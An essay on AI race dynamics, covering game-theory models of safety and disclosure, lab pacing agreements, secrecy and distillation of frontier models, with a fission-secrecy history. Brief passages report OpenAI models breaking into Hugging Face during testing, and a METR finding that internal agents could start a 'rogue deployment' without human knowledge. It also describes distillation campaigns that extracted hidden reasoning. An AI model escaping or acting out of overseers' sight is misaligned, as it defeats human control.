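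In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution causes its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan found that rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the ordinary business each lab would keep, but may speed up if it is small. In Gan's baseline model, rivals do not react to a slight slowdown but ease off after a large one.

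A common rule would have to limit how fast companies develop AI, and the White House Accord does not. In Gan's model, the hazard must still fall by 8.25% a month before the companies that signed the Accord will wait, because its controls and audits leave each company free to choose how much capability research to do. Companies would also break a voluntary promise to slow down, since each would gain by doing so.

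The Accord could still reduce the danger by making companies take more care. If its audits led every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would undo part of the benefit, because with less danger to fear they would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which is all they have left. With the same amount of safety research and a common limit on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

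## Does knowing how far rivals have got make developers more careful?

Labs would find it hard to keep to a common speed limit if they didn't know how fast the others were going. They could learn this from published test scores or from training figures like Pachocki's, without seeing one another's methods.

Revealing progress saves rivals little research, although proof that something is possible may encourage them to try it. It mainly changes what labs believe about the race. A lab that learns it is far ahead can take its time, but one that learns a rival is just behind may cut corners on safety. Three formal models differ on which effect is stronger, largely because their assumptions differ about what a lab can do with the information.

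### A race in which each team chooses once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster.

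A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. A high *µ* means differences in capability are large, so a team gains comparatively little by skimping on safety.

Each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. They did this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's.

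Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. If neither knows anything, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, a loss about as large as the gain. Both teams therefore stay at full safety.

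If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win, and a weak one takes more risk.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team's safety depends on its lead. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0. The stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.2, which gives it a score of 1.0. If it chose any more, it could lose to a weaker team that took no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the stronger team had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.6, for a 40% risk. But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, a leader that knows both can be completely safe. If it knew only its own, it would choose 0.9 and run a 10% risk.

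Public information therefore helps when the gap is wide and does harm when it is narrow. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
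| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, public information is safer than private information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share what they know about capabilities when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and to keep it private when either is high. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to agree on restraint.

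Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but labs can no longer choose it. In 2013 it was plausible that researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. A lab that can plot its progress over several generations of models, as OpenAI has, knows a good deal about its own capability. Ignorance also reduces the risk less when there are more teams. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give a 60% risk of disaster if teams don't know even their own capability, and about 67% whether they know only their own or everyone's, so publishing capabilities makes almost no difference in this example.

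### A race in which luck matters

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up, including the trade-off between safety and performance, but better performance only raises a player's chance of winning. The players are two states building a powerful military technology.

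How much a state raises its chance of winning by cutting safety depends on a number *m*, called decisiveness. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is about 2.718. Suppose two equally capable states have chosen the same safety level and one then cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 57% if *m* is 3, to 65% if *m* is 6, and to 88% if *m* is 20.

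When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so states take more care. The change is greatest when capabilities are public and the two states have similar capabilities, because the temptation to cut corners was strongest there. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that don't know how strong their rival is, and these states respond less to a change in *m*. Public information can therefore be riskier than private information in a decisive race but safer in a race with more luck. With *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the switch happens at *m* = 6.

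This qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' warning but doesn't overturn it, since their model is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite. For these values, even that limit offers little support for secrecy, because the risk under their formulas is about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the two effects with Cold War races. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed America was far behind, so America built missiles in a hurry. When it discovered the truth in 1961, America had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 America had more than 1,000. Sputnik illustrated the opposite effect, because it showed the Americans that a close rival had overtaken them. They revived a delayed satellite project and launched their own satellite four months later.

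These examples show that both effects are possible, but not how common either is. The missile race is also a poor test of secrecy, since Soviet leaders were boasting rather than keeping quiet. It may be a better warning about AI companies, which have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress and could frighten their rivals by doing so.

Whether disclosure is dangerous now depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows what will work, and more decisive once people are confident about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how much longer a bomb would take, and they cared more about speed.

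By this standard the AI race has become more decisive. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, according to the think tank IFP. On this model, that is a reason to be more cautious about disclosure than in 2023. But confidence that somebody will succeed soon is only a rough guide to *m*, which measures how reliably a small advantage decides who succeeds. Several labs could be certain the technology is near while luck still determined which got there first.

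The basic version also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, it rose, because each state received less of the benefit of its own caution. AI seems closer to this version, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any developer had won the race.

Neither model allows a developer to slow down and see whether its rival does the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognised that information could play a different role if states could respond to one another over time. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analysed one such pact, in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact enforces itself if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

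### Firms that can watch and respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Each firm can see the other's capability.

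A safety threshold also rises, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. It represents the most capable system that people can handle safely, given the state of alignment research and of the institutions that oversee AI. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

A firm advancing at full speed raises its own profits at a yearly rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a yearly rate *β*, where *α* is larger. When both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow at *α* − *β* a year. When both pace, which here means advancing at speed *g* exactly in step with safety, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*) a year, but there is no hazard.

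The comparison is easiest when the hazard is a constant *λ* anywhere above the threshold. If *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits, joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) for each unit of current profit and joint racing is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)). Pacing is therefore at least as good for both firms when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down. Suppose safety advances at 60% of the firms' top speed, so *g* = 0.6, and *α* − *β* is 0.10 a year. The firms then do better by pacing together if racing carries a hazard of at least 0.4 × 0.10, or 4% a year.

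This is not the full equilibrium condition. It compares two outcomes that the firms can reach only together, and a firm whose rival is determined to race cannot choose joint pacing. If a leader slows down alone, the rival's progress goes on hurting its profits as before, and it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, the whole return on the progress it has forgone. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds that larger figure. If *α* is 0.25 and *β* is 0.15, the figure is 10% a year, which gives three regions:

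| Hazard above the safety threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 4% a year | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| From 4% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

When the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising one.

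In the lowest region, seeing each other's progress does not make the firms more careful, because they prefer to race regardless. A 3% annual chance of disaster becomes about 26% over ten years, and the firms would accept it because they count only their own lost profits. A firm that also cared about the harm to everyone else would agree to pace even when the hazard was lower.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. One way to sustain pacing is for both firms to keep pace with safety until either one stops, and then to race forever. Each can see that its rival is keeping the bargain and knows that cheating would end it. In Gan's model, companies would break a voluntary promise to slow down because each would gain by doing so, but here the threat of renewed racing can remove that gain.

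That threat depends on each firm measuring its rival's capability accurately. If a firm mistook an ordinary improvement for cheating, it would start the race that both wanted to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees the other's capability exactly. But real labs have trouble measuring even their own, as Anthropic's outdated autonomy tests show.

If capability starts only slightly ahead of safety, a leader may pause until its rival and the safety work catch up. The leader keeps racing if the gap is large, because it would lose too much profit by waiting. Firms can therefore agree to keep pace with safety research more easily before the danger has grown large. Faster safety research also makes agreement easier, because the firms give up less by keeping pace with it. If *g* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the boundaries between the regions fall from 4% and 10% to 2% and 5%.

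### One choice or many

The same information about a rival that makes a team reckless in Armstrong's model can make a firm more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use a rival's capability only to judge how close the race is. If it is close, being careful is more likely to lose them the race, and rivals have no later chance to reward it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can agree to be careful as long as the other is, but only if they can see what the other is doing.

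Frontier labs are mostly in the second situation. They have released models and reacted to one another for years, and they expect to continue. But a lab that believes its next system will settle the race has no reason to fear how its rivals would respond afterwards, so its decision is much more like the one Armstrong's teams face. Openness about progress should therefore do the most good while labs still expect a long race, and could do harm near the end.

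The effect also depends on how labs disclose their progress. If a single figure shows that two labs are level, each learns that it has a close rival but gets no assurance that the rival will be careful. Regular reports from both would let each see whether the other had sped up.

Even when firms can respond, faster news doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both may go on until disaster is certain. The firms may also doubt whether their rival would ever stop. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. With an average delay of 2.5 units of time, two willing firms can still stop together at an agreed date. With an average delay of 1, they cannot, because proof that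 the other has stopped would come soon enough that each would rather wait for it. With an average delay of 0.5, it is worth stopping first, since a willing rival would soon follow.

The 8% is very pessimistic, and real labs can restart after a pause, so the exact figures have little bearing on AI companies. But the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could leave labs that distrust one another worse off.

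### Capabilities that rivals cannot yet see

Labs see the models their rivals release, which are often not their rivals' best. Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it would not release for months. The gap has since become more important, as Anthropic and OpenAI both keep much stronger models for internal use.

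Fudenberg and Koh extended *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* to cover this gap. In the extension, a model stays hidden for a fixed time *L* after a firm develops it, and brings in profits and creates danger only when the firm releases it. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore goes undetected for time *L* and builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* over a rival that is still pacing. The rival can then race too, but only at the same full speed, so it never catches up. If *g* is 0.6 and the lag is nine months, the first firm to race gains a permanent lead of 3.6 months of full-speed development.

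The formal result again depends on the hazard. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain joint pacing, however short the lag. If it is at least (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain it whatever the lag. In between, if the hazard stays below (1 − *g*)*α* at every level of capability, they can sustain it only if *L* is no longer than a critical lag *L*\*. At that lag, a firm is indifferent between pacing forever and cheating, where cheating means racing while its rival unwittingly paces and then racing against it.

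With the values used above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15% a year, the critical lag is about four and a half months if the hazard is 4.2% a year, 11 months if it is 4.5%, and 23 months if it is 5%. Kokotajlo's guess for the real lag was three to nine months. At a hazard of 4.2%, the firms could sustain pacing with a three-month gap but not with a nine-month one. At 5%, they could sustain it with either gap. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured *α*, *β* or the hazard for real labs. They suggest that the gap matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

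Hidden models are more dangerous in practice than this version assumes. OpenAI's escaped models were unreleased, and labs use their internal models to speed up research. If a hidden model can cause a disaster, a firm that races in secret takes on more risk, which discourages cheating, but the firm also gains a larger lead if the model helps to build the next one, which encourages it. It is unclear which effect is stronger, but either way a rival that watches only released products learns about the danger too late.

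Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release, and suggest that an evaluator inside the labs could track that progress. METR has shown that something like this is feasible. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access that included their raw chains of thought. It found that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as agents running without human knowledge or permission.

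But this was a pilot that covered one month, and METR was studying the risk from the models, not checking whether any lab had sped up. To support pacing, an evaluator would have to visit regularly and tell the other labs promptly if one of them broke the agreed pace. It could do this without revealing that lab's methods. Plan A would remove more of the lag by letting everyone watch the research, but rivals would then also see the methods.

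IFP found that state and federal laws require developers to disclose little about how capable their internal models are or how far they have automated AI research. It thinks that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to reveal the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models. Officials could act on these summaries, but rivals that never saw them could not use them to decide whether to keep pacing.

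IFP wants labs to publish much more of this voluntarily, including how their internal models compare with their public ones and how quickly they are improving. It argues that publishing general measures of progress would not change the balance between labs, because most labs already know them. If so, publication would inform the public but hardly change how rivals behave. Rivals would learn more from figures for a particular company, which are the figures that company has most reason to keep secret.

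### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and to strengthen security and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories wanted to make a pause possible but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not ask for one.

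*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from that day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Fortune reported that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI also said in a company statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

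Many people at the labs evidently believe they are in something like Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where each firm would slow down if the others did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

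The statement makes these preferences public, which may help. A lab that expects its rivals to race will race too, and it has less reason to expect this if those rivals' chief scientists have asked for the means to slow down. But signing required very little of the companies, and a lab that planned to race would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to wait. Almost half of the first signatories came from one company, and 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. Nobody can learn from a signature how capable a lab's internal models are.

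IFP criticised the statement for not justifying its claims in detail and for using "pacing" so vaguely that it could mean many different policies, but it supports developing some of the tools. It thinks the United States could probably enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, but that an agreement between countries would need better ways to check for cheating. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop them, along with a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what happens inside.

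## Can AI research be kept secret, and who gains when it is published?

Tyler thought it was a fantasy that anyone could hide the core methods of machine intelligence. His critic thought that when well-meaning developers publish, secretive ones gain an advantage and share nothing in return. If Tyler was right, a lab loses little by publishing, because its rivals would soon have had the finding anyway. The critic's argument holds only if secretive developers can use what others publish and keep their own findings from leaking.

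### How findings leave a lab

Research findings are harder to guard than a model's weights, which a lab can keep on a few secure servers. Findings are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a valuable one may be short enough to explain in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, identified 44 ways for an attacker to obtain them. Experts consulted for the report thought that spying through people and exploiting careless staff were highly feasible, even for attackers with few resources.

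Secrets most commonly leak when labs poach one another's researchers, but researchers who stay also gossip. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck describes getting good gossip about one company from friends at another, and occasionally hearing what seemed to be important trade secrets. Buck works on AI safety outside the labs, and guessed that an employee's private knowledge was worth about as much to that work as seeing public information and rumours 2.5 months early.

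Few researchers seem to leave America for China. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Some who returned to China became prominent, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist.

These figures are less reassuring for a lab with a secret, because it takes only one person to pass it to a rival. The 13 who left over six years amount to about 2% a year. If 50 people know a method and each has a 2% chance of taking it to a rival within a year, the chance that at least one will is about 64%. If only ten people know it, the chance is about 18%.

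Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore emphasise compartmentalisation most, dividing up information so that few employees know a whole method. The lower levels of their five-level security scheme require little beyond good industry practice. The top two would require government-standard vetting, isolated and shielded buildings, and limits on staff travel and communication. A company might need government help to meet these requirements. These measures would also slow research, so a lab that used them to protect its lead could lose part of that lead.

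Some employees steal AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Court cases cannot show how common such theft is, because they leave out thefts that are never detected.

A rival may also make the same discovery independently. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. If DeepMind had not published the laws, they would have stayed hidden from everyone except its closest rivals. Wasil and colleagues thought the paper may have increased the number of developers able to build powerful language models, and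 those newcomers were presumably smaller.

A product can show rivals that something is possible even when the lab hides its method. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning model o1, called Q\*, by November 2023 but didn't release o1 until September 2024. Other labs then produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after a closed model first reached its level (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). OpenAI's advantage therefore lasted about ten months while the product was hidden and about four months after its release.

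In another of Epoch AI's examples, a small team of academics with only limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Both cases suggest that rivals gain a good deal from learning which approach works, because they can then concentrate their effort on it. A lab that announces a breakthrough without explaining it may still give away much of the breakthrough's value.

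### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. Researchers call the copied model the teacher and the rival's model the student.

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's outputs, rarely transfers all of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a difficult science test. Among smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

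Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that the White House accused China in April 2026 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

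The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies alleged DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies also said the companies disguised their requests by sending them through false accounts and through resellers that removed identifying details, with software that switched routes when a provider blocked one. Some prompts, according to the agencies, asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover a chain of thought that the provider hides from customers.

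The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. It also says that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of data acquired this way. It says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", without claiming a larger role for the state. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

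The agencies suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, without telling them. Anthropic had to apologise for doing something similar with Fable 5. Any customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

Observers disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress in AI. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views appear in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. One, a November 2024 paper, describes how researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train a Qwen model, only two months after OpenAI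 released o1. The documents show that distillation is widespread in China, but not how much it improves the best models.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thought the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 settled part of the argument. He wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, could have made only a relatively small contribution to K3. Moonshot said that changes to the model's design and better training methods and data had made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. That is Moonshot's own figure, and the data could include another model's answers.

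Epoch AI's estimate falls between these positions. Epoch AI thinks distillation may save a developer several-fold in computing power, probably less than the tenfold advantage of the leading American labs, though it calls the evidence patchy. A student model also needs a lot of trial-and-error training of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

Recent restrictions are a poor test of whether losing access to American models makes Chinese models fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as American labs blocked distillation. But the US government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips at the time, so either restriction could explain a longer lag.

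Distillation is a consequence of selling access to a model, so a lab could not prevent it by ceasing to publish papers. Keeping the model in-house prevents it, at least until release, and Anthropic and OpenAI now do this with their strongest models.

### How far the followers trail

The best data on followers compare open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the closed models on sale at the time. Raschka matched each open-weight model with the earliest public closed model that had the same score on a general index. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version that measures hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on hacking, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight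 models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several abilities | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, in The Decoder | July | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | November | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
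| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private ones are probably a better guide. The lag also differs between skills. Kimi K3 ranked near the top of several general indexes, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models.

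All these figures leave out the leaders' unreleased models, so the followers are further behind than the table suggests. The figures are also a poor measure of how long methods stay secret. A follower may know every method and still trail because it has fewer chips. Another may come close to a leading model by distilling it, without knowing how the leader built it. Buck gives distillation as a reason to think that open-weight developers are further behind in algorithms than their models' scores suggest.

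Judging by the few known cases, a lab keeps a method to itself for anywhere from no time, as with Chinchilla, to a little over a year, as with reasoning models. Buck suspects that labs have fewer such secrets now. That could change if one lab used AI to speed up its research and pulled well ahead, because it would feel less pressure to release its models and outsiders would learn less from them.

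Tyler was therefore largely right that AI methods don't stay secret for long, but a careful lab may not need them to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If one lab made all that progress and kept each advance to itself for eight months, it would need only half as much computing power as its rivals to reach the same level. In Bostrom's example, the controls take six months, so eight months of secrecy could be enough.

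### What a reader can do with a published method

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that differences in computing power explain 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Company-specific techniques explain 14–18% of the differences among models overall. Better methods matter more away from the frontier, because they greatly reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level. A published method should therefore help a small developer reach an earlier level with less computing power, but the developer would still lack the computing power to reach the frontier. Publication still carries a risk if the earlier level is already dangerous.

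Published technical details may save a reader less than one would expect. A researcher who studied how GPT-3's methods spread estimated that disclosing all of the model's hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training) would save someone replicating a similar model between 1% and 20% of the computing cost. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, based its settings for GPT-NeoX-20B on GPT-3's, and the researcher's best guess was that this shortened the project by two weeks.

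A developer with enough chips must still find out what works on its own systems. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They could presumably skip many of those experiments if reading about other labs' methods were enough. After the experiments, a new training run takes perhaps three months. Some published ideas take even longer to spread. Researchers introduced Gated DeltaNet, a change to the way language models process text, in late 2024, and Lambert notes that related designs had reached frontier models by mid-2026.

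Developers that follow a leader save some of the cost of discovery. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power to train R1 as OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

These delays suggest how much of other developers' work an outsider can use. If findings appear evenly through a year and the outsider needs seven months to use each one, as with AlphaFold 2, it can use 42% of them by the end of that year. If it needs four months, it can use 67%. Both are below the 80% it would need to catch five sharers who can use all of one another's findings immediately. Over three years, it could use 81% even with a seven-month delay. Publishing therefore helps a secretive developer more in a long race than in a short one. The sharers would also need time to use one another's findings, which would make it easier for the outsider to keep up.

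Rivals with plenty of chips gain most when AI research is published. In July 2026 Lambert ranked the best models from Meta and Google DeepMind below Moonshot's Kimi K3, although both companies had far more money. By November, according to Tom's Hardware, both were ahead of the Chinese labs. While Meta and Google DeepMind were behind, a leading lab's unpublished methods would probably have been much more useful to them than to a small group of programmers or a covert project with few chips.

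Epoch AI also points out that knowledge flows both ways, since labs with large data centres read other people's papers and can copy open models. Moonshot publishes papers on its designs and releases its weights, while leading American labs keep many of their own methods private. The American labs are therefore more like Tyler's secretive developer than Moonshot is, and they are ahead. Their lead fits the critic's warning, but their advantage in computing power is a simpler explanation.

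### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists faced a similar choice on the eve of the Second World War. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

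On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to look for the extra neutrons. He suggested that such results might be kept out of the journals, because he feared what Nazi Germany would do with them. In March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University, as did a group led by Enrico Fermi. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with it, and the Americans asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

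Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its own evidence of the neutrons that month. Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, cabled to propose that everyone withhold further results. The group answered that the idea was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported related work. Szilard's side objected that the reported work was less revealing. Joliot-Curie decided to publish anyway, and the Columbia physicists then released their papers.

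On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is closer to 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to German military officials about the prospect of a nuclear explosive. The German education ministry called physicists to a meeting about uranium before the end of the month.

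Szilard had more success keeping a narrower secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were cheap graphite and very scarce heavy water. In 1940, measurements at Columbia showed that graphite would work if it was pure enough. Szilard wanted to withhold the result. Fermi thought this absurd, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard, and the result stayed unpublished.

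Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project chose heavy water instead and depended on one plant in Norway for it. Norwegian commandos sabotaged the plant in 1943, and the project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's team achieved one with graphite in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

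Bothe might have found his mistake if he had seen the Columbia measurements. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had pointed out the problem of impurities, and the army seems to have judged that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. Germany also spent far less on its project than the United States did. Keeping the measurements secret may therefore have denied Germany a reactor or made little difference.

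American physicists went on publishing other work on uranium until June 1940, when Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson announced the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium. British scientists protested, and American editors began sending papers on uranium to a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit. Authors agreed to delay publication, and research on fission soon disappeared from American journals.

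In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and nothing on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded from this silence that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The government restarted uranium research that autumn, though his letter may not have been decisive, since spies had already sent reports from Britain.

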